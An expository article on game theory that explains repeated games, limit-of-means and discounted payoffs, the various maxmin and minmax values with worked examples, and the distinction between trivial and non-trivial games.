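# Trivial and non-trivial games, and the minmax threshold in repeated play

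## Stage games, repeated games and long-run payoffs

Game theory uses mathematics to study decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. A two-player game is trivial for a player whose best reply earns the same payoff whatever the opponent does, and non-trivial if that payoff depends on the opponent's choice. Rock-Paper-Scissors is trivial for both players, since every choice has a reply that beats it. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, use these terms in asking when an algorithm that plays a game repeatedly has a best reply that no other algorithm can carry out. The minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which an opponent can hold a player who replies well. A player's best reply always earns exactly this payoff in a trivial game, and can earn more in a non-trivial one. The minmax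 payoff also appears in the folk theorems, which describe the long-run payoffs that players can sustain in repeated play.

### Games with one round

A normal-form game consists of a set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff function u_i for each player i. An action profile specifies one action per player, and u_i assigns a number to every profile. The players choose simultaneously, which means that nobody learns another player's choice before making their own. They don't have to act at the same instant. For example, Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A Course in Game Theory*, describe people at separate terminals who each send a message to a central computer. A two-player game can be written as a table called a payoff matrix. One player picks the row, the other picks the column, and the cell where they meet contains both payoffs, with the row player's first.

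The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate cells. If neither confesses, each spends a year in prison, and if both confess, each spends three. A suspect who confesses alone goes free, and the other gets four years. Write C ("cooperate") for staying silent and D ("defect") for confessing, and let the payoff be four minus the years in prison:

| Prisoner's Dilemma | C | D |
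|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's action is a best response to the opponent's action if no other action would earn the player more against it. Formally, a_i is a best response to a_-i, the actions of everyone except player i, when u_i(a_i, a_-i) ≥ u_i(b_i, a_-i) for every action b_i that player i has. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, D is the best response both to C, where it earns 4 instead of 3, and to D, where it earns 1 instead of 0. D is therefore a dominant action, which means it earns more than the alternative whatever the opponent does. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's action is a best response to the others' actions, so nobody gains by changing alone. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is (D, D), even though both players would be better off at (C, C).

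Deadlock has the same dominant action but no dilemma:

| Deadlock | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In Deadlock, D earns 3 against C and 2 against D, while C earns 1 against C and 0 against D. Again (D, D) is the only equilibrium, but this time both players prefer it to (C, C). The one-round game is rather dull because self-interest and mutual benefit don't conflict. But a player who defects still earns more when the opponent plays C, and that difference starts to matter when the game is repeated.

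In the Stag Hunt neither action is dominant. The story comes from Rousseau: hunters can bring down a deer only together, and any of them may run off after a hare instead. In Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, a hare is first worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of the stag is worth 4, and hunting stag alone is worth nothing. Skyrms also counts as a Stag Hunt a variant in which the hare hunter does better when the other hunts stag, because there is then no competition for the hares. The matrix below is of that sort:

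| Stag Hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Hare** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are equilibria. The first gives both players a higher payoff, but hunting stag risks a payoff of 0, while hunting hare guarantees at least 1. Each player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do.

The last of the four running games is Matching Pennies. Each player shows one side of a coin. The row player wins a dollar from the column player if the sides match and loses a dollar if they differ:

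| Matching Pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In every cell one of the players has lost and would rather have shown the other side, so no pair of actions is an equilibrium. But players can also randomise. A pure strategy in a one-round game is an action, while a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and its payoff is the expected payoff. Suppose the column player shows heads with probability q. The row player then earns 2q − 1 on average from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. Unless q is one half, one of these is larger, so the row player will choose it every time, and the column player will want to exploit that. When both players randomise half and half, each earns 0 on average and neither can do better by changing strategy. The Stag Hunt also has a mixed equilibrium besides its two pure ones. If each hunter goes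 for the stag with probability one half, stag and hare both have an expected payoff of 1.5.

Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies, some or all of which may be pure. The proof takes any profile of mixed strategies and shifts each player's probabilities towards the pure strategies that would do better than the player's current mix. This shift is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one profile unchanged. Any mix contains at least one pure strategy that does no better than the mix as a whole. If another pure strategy did better than the mix, the shift would take probability away from the first and change the profile. In an unchanged profile, therefore, no player can gain by changing strategy, so the profile is an equilibrium.

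### Playing the same game forever

In a repeated game, the same players play one of these games, called the stage game, for infinitely many rounds. After each round, everyone sees what everyone did. Nothing else links the rounds, since the payoff matrix stays the same and no one carries over any resources. But as Wolitzky (2024) stresses in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, players can base their choices on past play, which lets them reward and punish each other.

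A history is the list of action profiles so far. In a two-player game with two actions each, there are 4^T possible histories of length T. A (pure) strategy in the repeated game is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. A plan for only the first three rounds needs an instruction for 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories, so a player has 2^21, or about two million, plans to choose from. The rule has to cover even histories that could never arise if the player followed it. A strategy can include threats because it gives instructions for histories that the players mean to avoid.

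Players can also randomise in the repeated game. Sorin (1992), in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, uses behavioural strategies, which give a probability for each action after each history. By Kuhn's theorem, players who remember everything can achieve with these strategies whatever they could achieve by drawing one complete pure strategy at random before the first round.

### Two ways to value a stream of payoffs

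A pair of strategies produces an infinite stream of payoffs for each player, x_1, x_2, x_3 and so on. To speak of best responses one has to turn the stream into a single number. The limit-of-means payoff is the long-run average per round:

lim inf (as T → ∞) of (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_T) / T

The long-run payoff uses the limit inferior because the average payoff may not converge. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma the players play (C, C) for one round, (D, D) for two, (C, C) for four, (D, D) for eight, and so on, doubling the block length each time. The average then keeps oscillating between values near 7/3 and values near 5/3, so the limit inferior is 5/3. When the average does converge, the limit inferior equals the limit.

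The discounted payoff instead gives each later round less weight, by a further factor δ between 0 and 1:

(1 − δ) · (x_1 + δ·x_2 + δ²·x_3 + …)

In *Notes for Economics 200c*, Ali (2011) interprets δ as either a measure of patience or the probability that the game continues for another round. Under the second interpretation, δ = 0.9 implies a game that lasts ten rounds on average. Multiplying the discounted sum of payoffs by 1 − δ makes a constant payoff of 2 in every round worth exactly 2, since 1 + δ + δ² + … equals 1/(1 − δ). Payoffs in the repeated game are therefore on the same scale as payoffs in the stage game, as Manea (2016) notes in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*.

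Take a stream on which the two criteria differ only slightly. The players of the Prisoner's Dilemma play (C, C) in odd rounds and (D, D) in even rounds, so each receives 3, 1, 3, 1 and so on. After an even number of rounds the average is exactly 2. After an odd number T it is 2 + 1/T, so the limit-of-means payoff is 2. Under discounting, the stream consists of copies of the pair 3 + δ, each copy worth δ² times the one before:

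(1 − δ)(3 + δ)(1 + δ² + δ⁴ + …) = (1 − δ)(3 + δ) / (1 − δ²) = (3 + δ) / (1 + δ)

This is about 2.33 for δ = 0.5 and 2.05 for δ = 0.9, and it approaches 2 as δ approaches 1. It is always above 2 because the better round comes first. If the players began with (D, D), the payoff would be (1 + 3δ)/(1 + δ), which is below 2 by the same amount. The limit of means is 2 whichever round comes first.

Under limit-of-means, no finite number of rounds affects the comparison between streams. A player would prefer a million rounds of 0 followed by 2 forever to a steady 1. Osborne and Rubinstein find this preference strange at first sight but compare it to the attitude of people in nationalist struggles. They also compare a stream of M zeros followed by 1 forever with a single 1 followed by zeros. The first is better under limit-of-means for every M. Under discounting, the first is worth δ^M and the second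 1 − δ, so with δ = 0.9 the second is better once M reaches 22. The two criteria do agree in one direction, since a stream that is better than another under limit-of-means is also better under discounting for every δ close enough to 1.

Economists mostly use discounting. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) attributes this to technical convenience and to the realistic idea that the distant future matters little for decisions today, but adds that many people dislike some of discounting's consequences for repeated games. Sorin mentions a practical drawback, which is that the analysis requires precise knowledge of the discount factor. Dargaj and Simonsen use only the limit of means. Both criteria are needed below, because some results hold under one but fail, or need extra conditions, under the other.

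### Equilibrium after every history

Best response and Nash equilibrium are defined for the repeated game as they are for the stage game, with strategies in place of actions and long-run payoffs in place of stage-game payoffs. But a Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that the player making it would not want to carry out. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes this by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every history, including those that never occur if the players follow their strategies.

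In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the grim trigger strategy plays C until somebody has played D, and then plays D forever. If both players use it, each earns 3 per round. A player who defects gets 4 once and at most 1 per round afterwards, for a discounted payoff of at most 4(1 − δ) + δ = 4 − 3δ. This is no better than 3 when δ is at least 1/3. Once somebody has defected, playing (D, D) forever is itself an equilibrium, so the threat is credible and the pair of strategies is subgame-perfect.

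Tit-for-tat, which Ali uses in an exercise on this point, starts with C and then copies the opponent's last action. For δ above 1/3, it too is a Nash equilibrium when both players use it. Suppose the opponent has just defected once. A player who retaliates, as tit-for-tat prescribes, starts an endless alternation of defections and earns 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, worth 4/(1 + δ). A player who plays C instead restores mutual cooperation and earns 3 in every round, which is worth more. Tit-for-tat is therefore not subgame-perfect at these values of δ, because the player does better by not punishing the defection.

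### Which payoffs are possible at all

A payoff profile lists one payoff per player. It is feasible if it is a weighted average of the profiles in the stage game's matrix. The alternating path above gave each player a long-run average of 2, and (2, 2) is half of (3, 3) plus half of (1, 1). Players can achieve any average with rational weights by repeating a cycle in which each cell appears in proportion to its weight. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the feasible profiles fill the quadrilateral with corners (3, 3), (4, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 4).

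Players who repeat a game can get average payoffs that they could not get by randomising independently in a single round. In an example from Ali, Ann and Bob have broken up and want above all to avoid each other. Each can hear Led Zeppelin or Rush. If they go to different concerts, the one who hears Led Zeppelin gets 3 and the other gets 1. If they meet, both get 0. By taking turns they average 2 each. If they toss coins separately in a single round, they sometimes meet, so their expected payoffs add up to less than 4.

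Discounted payoffs are guaranteed to be feasible only if the players share the same δ. Suppose Bob, with δ = 0.5, hears Led Zeppelin in the first two rounds, and Ann, with δ = 0.9, hears it in every round after that. Bob's discounted payoff is 2.5 and Ann's is 2.62. Their total of 5.12 is higher than the total in any cell of the matrix, and so higher than any average of cells. Ann, who is more patient, has in effect lent Bob early payoffs in return for later ones. The standard results avoid this by assuming a common discount factor.

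Not every feasible profile is a plausible outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, (0, 4) is feasible because the row player could cooperate forever while the column player defects. But the row player can earn at least 1 in every round by playing D, whatever the column player does. This raises two questions: how low an opponent can push a player who responds well, and how much above that level repetition can sustain.

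## What a player can guarantee: maxmin and the versions of minmax

How low an opponent can push a player's payoff depends on what each side knows when it chooses. In Matching Pennies, the row player wins a dollar every time if the column player has to show a coin first, loses a dollar every time if the order is reversed, and breaks even on average if both toss their coins. Game theorists have separate names for these numbers, although they often shorten several of them to "minmax".

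### Who commits first

Suppose that nobody randomises. If player i has to commit to an action and the opponent then picks the most damaging reply, the most that player i can secure is the pure maxmin:

pure maxmin = max over a_i of min over a_-i of u_i(a_i, a_-i)

If the opponent commits first, player i sees the action and earns the best-response payoff against it, which Dargaj and Simonsen write as M_i(a_-i). An opponent who wants to do harm picks the action that makes this payoff smallest. The result is the pure minmax:

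pure minmax = min over a_-i of M_i(a_-i) = min over a_-i of max over a_i of u_i(a_i, a_-i)

In both formulas the outer operator belongs to the side that moves first.

A player can also commit to probabilities and leave the action to chance. The other side may then know the probabilities but not the result of the draw, as von Stengel (2022) puts it in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*. Write s_i for a mixed strategy of player i, s_-i for the mixed strategies of the opponents, and let u_i stand for the expected payoff. This gives two more values:

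mixed maxmin = max over s_i of min over a_-i of u_i(s_i, a_-i)

mixed minmax = min over s_-i of max over a_i of u_i(a_i, s_-i)

The side that moves second uses a single action in these formulas. Mixing would not help it, because a mixture's expected payoff is a weighted average of its actions' payoffs, which is never higher than the highest of them or lower than the lowest.

If player i faces several opponents, the mixed minmax assumes that each of them randomises independently. The correlated minmax instead lets them draw their joint action from one distribution c, as if they shared a coin that player i cannot see:

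correlated minmax = min over c of max over a_i of u_i(a_i, c)

A single opponent has nobody to coordinate with, so in a two-player game the mixed and correlated minmax are the same.

The names for these values vary by author. *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) calls the mixed minmax the threat value and the mixed maxmin the security value. *Rational Generating Functions and Integer Programming Games* (2008) uses "pure threat point" for the list of all players' pure minmax values. In work on repeated games, *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) uses the mixed minmax as the threshold, while *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) uses the correlated minmax.

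### The order of the values with one opponent

In every two-player game,

pure maxmin ≤ mixed maxmin = mixed minmax ≤ pure minmax.

The two inequalities hold because an action is a mixed strategy that gives a single action probability 1. When player i may also randomise, the maximum runs over a larger set of strategies, so it cannot fall. When the opponent may also randomise, the minimum runs over a larger set, so it cannot rise.

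Half of the equality is also easy to prove. If player i uses a strategy that secures the mixed maxmin, and the opponent uses one that holds player i to the mixed minmax, then player i earns at least the mixed maxmin and at most the mixed minmax. The mixed maxmin therefore cannot exceed the mixed minmax. The harder half is to show that there is never a gap between them, which John von Neumann did in 1928. This result is known as the minimax theorem. It means that when both players can randomise, it makes no difference which of them must reveal its probabilities first.

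Von Neumann's theorem concerns zero-sum games, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses. But it also applies to player i in any two-player game, since none of the formulas contains the opponent's payoffs. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) explain in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that one can replace the real opponent with an imaginary one whose payoff is −u_i, and who therefore cares only about harming player i.

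In Matching Pennies, the row player can lose a dollar whichever side of the coin they show, so their pure maxmin is −1. They can win a dollar if they know which side the column player will show, so their pure minmax is 1. Either player can fix the average payoff at 0 by tossing their coin, so the row player's mixed maxmin is at least 0 and their mixed minmax is at most 0. Since the maxmin cannot exceed the minmax, both are 0.

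In the Prisoner's Dilemma, C could earn as little as 0 and D as little as 1, so the pure maxmin is 1. The best response earns 4 against C and 1 against D, so the pure minmax is 1 as well. The mixed values lie between these two and must also be 1. The same reasoning settles Deadlock and the Stag Hunt:

| Row player's value | Pure maxmin | Mixed maxmin and minmax | Pure minmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching Pennies** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
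| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Deadlock** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Randomising makes no difference in the last three games, because in each of them the player's safest action is a best response to the opponent's most harmful action.

### Finding the mixed value with a linear program

In larger games one can't usually guess the right probabilities, but linear programming finds them. A linear program asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear expression whose variables satisfy linear equations and inequalities. The following game, which Hargreaves Heap and Seven take from a 1964 paper by John Harsanyi, is small enough to solve by hand:

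| Harsanyi's game | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

The row player's pure maxmin is 1, from Bottom, and the pure minmax is 2, when the column player chooses Right. Suppose the column player chooses Left with probability q_L and Right with probability q_R. Top then earns 3q_L, Bottom earns q_L + 2q_R, and a row player who knows the probabilities takes the larger of the two. "The larger of the two" is not a linear expression. The standard way round this, which von Stengel sets out, is to add a variable v that must be at least as large as the payoff from every row, and then make v as small as possible:

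minimise v, subject to 3q_L ≤ v, q_L + 2q_R ≤ v, q_L + q_R = 1, and q_L, q_R ≥ 0

The solution is q_L = q_R = 1/2 and v = 3/2. The row player's own problem has the same form. If p_T and p_B are the probabilities of Top and Bottom, the program is

maximise w, subject to 3p_T + p_B ≥ w, 2p_B ≥ w, p_T + p_B = 1, and p_T, p_B ≥ 0

and its solution is p_T = 1/4, p_B = 3/4 and w = 3/2. The row player's three values are therefore 1, 3/2 and 2, all different.

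The second solution also proves that the column player can't do better in the first problem. Adding one quarter of the inequality for Top to three quarters of the inequality for Bottom gives a left-hand side of (3/2)(q_L + q_R), which is always 3/2, so v is at least 3/2 whatever the column player does. The weights 1/4 and 3/4 are the row player's maxmin strategy. By the duality theorem of linear programming, such weights always exist for a pair of programs like this one, and the minimax theorem follows immediately.

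Von Stengel recounts that in October 1947 George Dantzig explained his first ideas about linear programming to von Neumann, who responded with a lecture on duality and conjectured that it was equivalent to the minimax theorem. In 1951 Dantzig published a proof of duality from the minimax theorem, but it needed an extra assumption, and Ilan Adler repaired the proof only in 2013.

For a general two-player game, the opponent's program has one variable for each of the opponent's actions, plus v, and one inequality for each of the player's actions. Computers can solve it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the payoff matrix.

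### Several opponents and a shared coin

With more than one opponent, it matters whether they can coordinate. Hansen and colleagues analyse a class of three-player games that includes the following one. Player 1 chooses a or b, while players 2 and 3 each choose 0 or 1. Player 1 receives:

| Player 1's payoff | Both choose 0 | One chooses 0, the other 1 | Both choose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
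| **b** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If players 2 and 3 try to hurt player 1 using fixed actions, player 1 can still get 1, because every column of the table contains a 1. The pure minmax is therefore 1.

If the opponents share a coin, they can both choose 0 on heads and both choose 1 on tails. Player 1 then earns 1/2 on average from either action. They cannot push the payoff lower, because player 1 can choose a or b with equal probability, which earns 1/2 on average when the opponents match and 1 when they don't. So the correlated minmax and the mixed maxmin are both 1/2.

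If the opponents randomise separately, choosing 0 with probabilities p and q, action a earns 1 − pq and action b earns 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). Player 1 takes the better of the two. To hold player 1 below 3/4, the opponents need both pq and (1 − p)(1 − q) to exceed 1/4, so the product of the two would have to exceed 1/16. This is impossible, because the product equals p(1 − p) times q(1 − q), and neither of these factors can exceed 1/4. If p and q are both one half, player 1 earns exactly 3/4, which is therefore the mixed minmax. Without a shared coin, the opponents' choices then differ half the time, and player 1 gets the full payoff whenever they do.

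For any number of opponents the order is

pure maxmin ≤ mixed maxmin = correlated minmax ≤ mixed minmax ≤ pure minmax.

The equality holds because a group with a shared coin acts as a single opponent whose actions are the group's joint actions, so von Neumann's theorem applies. The next two inequalities hold because independent randomising is a special case of coordinated randomising, and fixed actions are a special case of independent randomising.

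As Hargreaves Heap and Seven note, the mixed maxmin is the same whether the opponents' choices are independent or correlated, so player 1 cannot secure more than 1/2 even against opponents who have no shared coin. Once player 1 has settled on probabilities, some fixed pair of opponents' actions is as harmful as any mixture. If player 1 gives a more weight, for example, both opponents can choose 0. Player 1 gets 3/4 or more against independent opponents only by knowing their probabilities and responding to them.

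The minimax theorem fails for independent opponents because an average of two independent plans need not be independent. "Both choose 0" and "both choose 1" each require no coordination, but playing one or the other with equal probability requires a shared coin. Buck, Babyak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* that this makes finding the mixed minmax a nonconvex problem, whereas finding the correlated minmax is still a linear program. The mixed minmax can be irrational even when every payoff is 0 or 1. In another example from Hansen and colleagues, player 1 has three actions, the opponents have two each, and the mixed minmax is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38. With a shared coin, the opponents can hold player 1 to 1/3 in that game. Computing the mixed minmax is hard in general with three or more players.

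How much a shared coin helps two players against a third depends on the game. Buck and colleagues compare two versions of odds and evens, in which three players each show "one" or "two". In "odd man out", a player who differs from the other two pays each of them one unit. Two players with a shared coin can always match each other, so that the third player loses 1 on average, but if they randomise separately, they can't force any loss. In "odd man in", the two who match each pay one unit to the player who differs. Two players can force a loss without a coin by showing different numbers, because the third player then always matches one of them and loses 1. Buck and colleagues also solved a continuous version of three-player guts poker and proved that two players who randomise separately gain nothing by teaming up against the third.

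The choice of threshold affects which long-run payoffs count as individually rational. In the game with a and b, an average of 0.6 for player 1 is above Halpern and colleagues' threshold but below Benso's. The appropriate threshold depends on whether the punishers can share random numbers that the punished player cannot predict. Halpern and colleagues show that punishers can sometimes do this even without a private channel. They use public-key encryption to exchange a random seed through their moves, and a player with limited computing power cannot work out the seed by watching.

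### Two meanings of "guarantee"

Authors often describe the minmax as what a player can guarantee. That description could refer to either of two numbers, depending on what the player can predict.

In a repeated game, a player who can predict the opponent's next action can choose a best response to it in every round. This earns M_i(a_-i), which is at least the pure minmax whatever the action is. Dargaj and Simonsen consider only pure strategies, so a player who knows the opponent's strategy can work out the next action. In Matching Pennies, the player would win a dollar in every round. This is why Dargaj and Simonsen define trivial games with the pure minmax rather than the mixed one.

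If the opponent tosses a fresh coin each round, knowing their strategy doesn't reveal their next action. In that case, or if the player knows nothing about the opponent's strategy, the player can be sure only of the mixed maxmin, which is 0 in Matching Pennies. This guarantee holds only on average, since a player who randomises may still lose any particular round. But if the player draws afresh from the maxmin strategy every round, their long-run average payoff will, with probability 1, be no lower than the mixed maxmin, even against an opponent who adapts to all past play. The most a player can guarantee in a single round without relying on luck is the pure maxmin, which is −1 in Matching Pennies.

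Being able to predict the opponent is worth up to a dollar a round in Matching Pennies, but it adds nothing to the guarantee in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where all the values are 1. A player who has to learn the opponent's strategy from past play needs other methods.

The guarantee is a lower bound on the player's payoff, and best-responding to each round separately may not be the best way to play the repeated game. Against grim trigger in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who best-responds in every round never gets less than the minmax payoff, but earns less in the long run than one who cooperates.

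### When playing safe pays

A maxmin strategy guards against an opponent who wants to do harm, but most opponents pursue their own interests. Hargreaves Heap and Seven asked how much people lose by playing it anyway. In a Nash equilibrium no player earns less than the mixed maxmin, since anyone who did would switch to a maxmin strategy. This doesn't show that equilibrium play earns more than maxmin play, because the mixed maxmin is only the amount a maxmin player is sure of. Two maxmin players who meet can earn more than that, since neither is trying to hurt the other.

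Their main example is a symmetric game with three actions:

| Row player's payoff | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| **y** | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| **z** | 8 | 4 | 3 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose x half the time and y and z a quarter of the time each, and both earn 5.75. The maxmin strategy chooses y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8. It guarantees 5.5, but two players who both use it earn 6.125 each. When a maxmin player meets an equilibrium player, the maxmin player earns 5.75 and the equilibrium player earns 5.625. If the two types meet at random, the maxmin players therefore do better on average. Hargreaves Heap and Seven use this result to challenge an old argument by the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman that competition eliminates those who don't maximise.

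However, an opponent who recognises a maxmin player can do even better by playing the best response, y, which earns 7.625 in this game. Hargreaves Heap and Seven reply with a second game, in which the maxmin player earns 8 and an opponent who plays the best response earns 7. A maxmin player can therefore earn more than someone who responds perfectly. The responder in that game still gains by responding well, because playing maxmin too would have earned them only 6.

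Some of their economic examples help explain the advantage. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is 12 minus their total output. In equilibrium, each firm produces 4 units and earns 16. If each can produce at most 6 units, a maxmin firm prepares for a rival that produces all 6, and therefore produces only 3. When both firms do this, the price is higher and each earns 18. But with a capacity of 10, the same caution leads each firm to produce 1 unit and earn 10, and with a capacity of 12, neither produces anything. Caution helps here only when it happens to reduce the harm the firms do to each other, and too much caution leaves them with less than they would earn in equilibrium.

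The players' best responses do not determine which rule gives the higher payoff. Adding a bonus that depends only on the opponent's action to a player's payoffs leaves every best response and equilibrium the same, but it can change the minmax. For example, if the row player in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 3 more whenever the column player defects, D is still better than C by exactly 1 in both columns, but the row player's minmax rises from 1 to 4. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that bonuses of this kind can always make the maxmin guarantee at least as high as the payoff from a chosen equilibrium, without changing that payoff.

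To compare the two rules, Hargreaves Heap and Seven counted all 60,480 symmetric three-action games in which a player ranks the nine outcomes without ties, allowing only pure strategies. One third of these games have exactly one equilibrium. Among those, maxmin play leads to the equilibrium in 72.7%, both players do better under maxmin in 3.9%, and both do better in equilibrium in 23.4%. Hargreaves Heap and Seven conclude that neither rule is always better, which is true, but where the rules lead to different outcomes, the equilibrium is better for both players about six times as often as maxmin is.

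When each player has only two actions, maxmin play can never give both players more than every equilibrium does. In the Stag Hunt, it leads both players to hunt hare, which is the worse of the two pure equilibria. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on the hunters expecting the same equilibrium.

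## When the opponent's action changes what a best response earns

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, Paper beats Rock, Scissors beats Paper and Rock beats Scissors. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the row player's payoffs are as follows, and the column player's are the same with the opposite sign:

| Row player's payoff | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
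| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A player who knows the opponent's next choice can always win 1. The opponent's choice determines which action wins, but not how much it wins. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the best response earns 4 if the opponent cooperates and only 1 if the opponent defects.

To separate the two kinds of game, Dargaj and Simonsen compare the pure minmax with the maximum payoff M_i, which is the largest payoff that player i can receive anywhere in the stage game. The game is trivial for player i if the two are equal:

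M_i = min over a_-i of M_i(a_-i)

A game is non-trivial for player i if M_i, the player's highest payoff in the matrix, is larger than the player's lowest best-response payoff across the opponent's pure actions. M_i can't be smaller, because every best-response payoff is one of the payoffs in the matrix. Rock-Paper-Scissors is trivial because both numbers are 1, while the Prisoner's Dilemma is non-trivial because M_i is 4 and the lowest best-response payoff is 1.

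An equivalent condition is that player i's best-response payoff is the same against every action of the opponent. If player i chooses the row, M_i appears in at least one column and is the best-response payoff there. M_i is therefore the largest best-response payoff, and the pure minmax is the smallest. These two are equal exactly when all the best-response payoffs are equal.

A game is trivial for the row player if every column contains that player's highest payoff in the game, and trivial for the column player if every row contains that player's highest payoff. Rock-Paper-Scissors meets both conditions, so it is trivial for both players.

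The definition depends only on what the opponent can do, not on the opponent's own payoffs. Deadlock is non-trivial for both players because the best response earns 3 against C and 2 against D, even though an opponent who plays C as a reward gives up 2 and may well not want to. A game is also non-trivial for a player with only one action if that player's payoff depends on the opponent's choice, even though the player has no choices for the opponent to reward.

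### The payoff must stay the same, but the action can change

It is easy to misread the definition as requiring the same action to be the best response every time. But a player's best action can change while its payoff stays the same, or the reverse. The simplest game in which neither changes pays the row player 1 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row, whatever the opponent does. Together with three of the running examples, it fills all four combinations:

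| Row player | Best-response payoff stays the same | Best-response payoff varies |
|---|---|---|
| **Best-response action stays the same** | Top row pays 1, bottom row 0: trivial | Prisoner's Dilemma (4 or 1): non-trivial |
| **Best-response action varies** | Matching Pennies (always 1): trivial | Stag Hunt (3 or 1): non-trivial |

The two non-trivial entries depend only on the order of the payoffs. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) defines the common symmetric two-by-two games by the order of four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone. In every Prisoner's Dilemma the order is T > R > P > S, so the best response earns T against a cooperator and P against a defector, and T is larger. In the Stag Hunt the order is R > T > P > S, so the best response earns R against a cooperator and P against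 a defector, and R is larger.

In an anti-coordination game, where T and S are both above R and P, each player wants to do the opposite of the other. The best response then earns T or S, so the game is trivial for a player exactly when those two payoffs are equal. Ann and Bob's concert game is an example. Each gets 3 for hearing Led Zeppelin alone and 1 for hearing Rush alone, so the game is non-trivial for both.

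A game's best responses therefore cannot show whether the game is trivial. In *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010), Candogan, Menache and colleagues make the reason precise by splitting any game into three parts. One of these, the nonstrategic part, consists of payoffs that depend only on what the other players do. Like the bonuses in Hargreaves Heap and Seven's argument, these payoffs can change what a best response earns but not which action is a best response. *Simple Characterizations of Potential Games and Zero-sum Games* (2016) calls a game "passive" if it consists only of such payoffs.

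In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the row player's payoffs average 3.5 in the first column and 0.5 in the second. Subtracting each column's average leaves −0.5 for C and 0.5 for D in both columns. D is still the best response, but it now earns the same whatever the opponent does, so the game is now trivial. If the column player's payoffs are changed in the same way, (D, D) becomes the best outcome for both players, so there is no longer a dilemma. The opponent's power to reward and punish in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore came entirely from the column averages, which are the nonstrategic part of the payoffs.

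Adding M_i − M_i(a_-i) to all of player i's payoffs against each opponent action a_-i makes any game trivial for player i, because every best-response payoff becomes M_i. Adding 1 to player i's payoffs in a single column makes any trivial game non-trivial, as long as the opponent has at least two actions. These changes don't affect how a player should respond in a single round. They can matter in a repeated game, where the opponent's choice of column may depend on the player's earlier actions.

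Candogan and colleagues show that changing only the nonstrategic part of a game is enough to make its Nash equilibria coincide with its Pareto-optimal profiles, those where nobody can gain without someone else losing.

### Reward and punishment

The idea goes back to Fortnow and Whang (1994), in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*. They compared the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as here, to Matching Pennies, and observed that the column player can "reward (or punish)" the row player for earlier play in the first game but not in the second. For a game in which each player has two actions, they wrote the condition for this as

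max(u_I(a_1, A_1), u_I(a_2, A_1)) ≠ max(u_I(a_1, A_2), u_I(a_2, A_2))

where a_1 and a_2 are player I's actions and A_1 and A_2 are player II's. Each side of the formula is a best-response payoff. All of Fortnow and Whang's results about the Prisoner's Dilemma hold for every two-by-two game that satisfies this condition. Their results about Matching Pennies hold for "nontrivial games" in which the two sides are equal. This is confusing, because Dargaj and Simonsen call exactly those games trivial. Fortnow and Whang presumably meant only to leave out degenerate cases, such as a game that pays 1 everywhere.

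Dargaj and Simonsen's definition extends the condition to any number of actions. A game is non-trivial if at least two of the opponent's columns give different best-response payoffs. With three or more columns, some may still give the same best-response payoff.

In a trivial game, a player who can predict the opponent's next action only has to play a best response to it. This earns the maximum payoff in every round, so no earlier action could have made the round worth more. In a non-trivial game, the player also has to consider how the current action will affect the opponent's later ones. This allows an algorithm to play so that no other algorithm can respond optimally, and it also makes some opponents very slow to learn.

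A game can be non-trivial for one player and trivial for the other. Fortnow and Whang use such a game in one of their proofs. The column player always gets 0, and the column player's action alone decides whether the row player gets 0 or 1.

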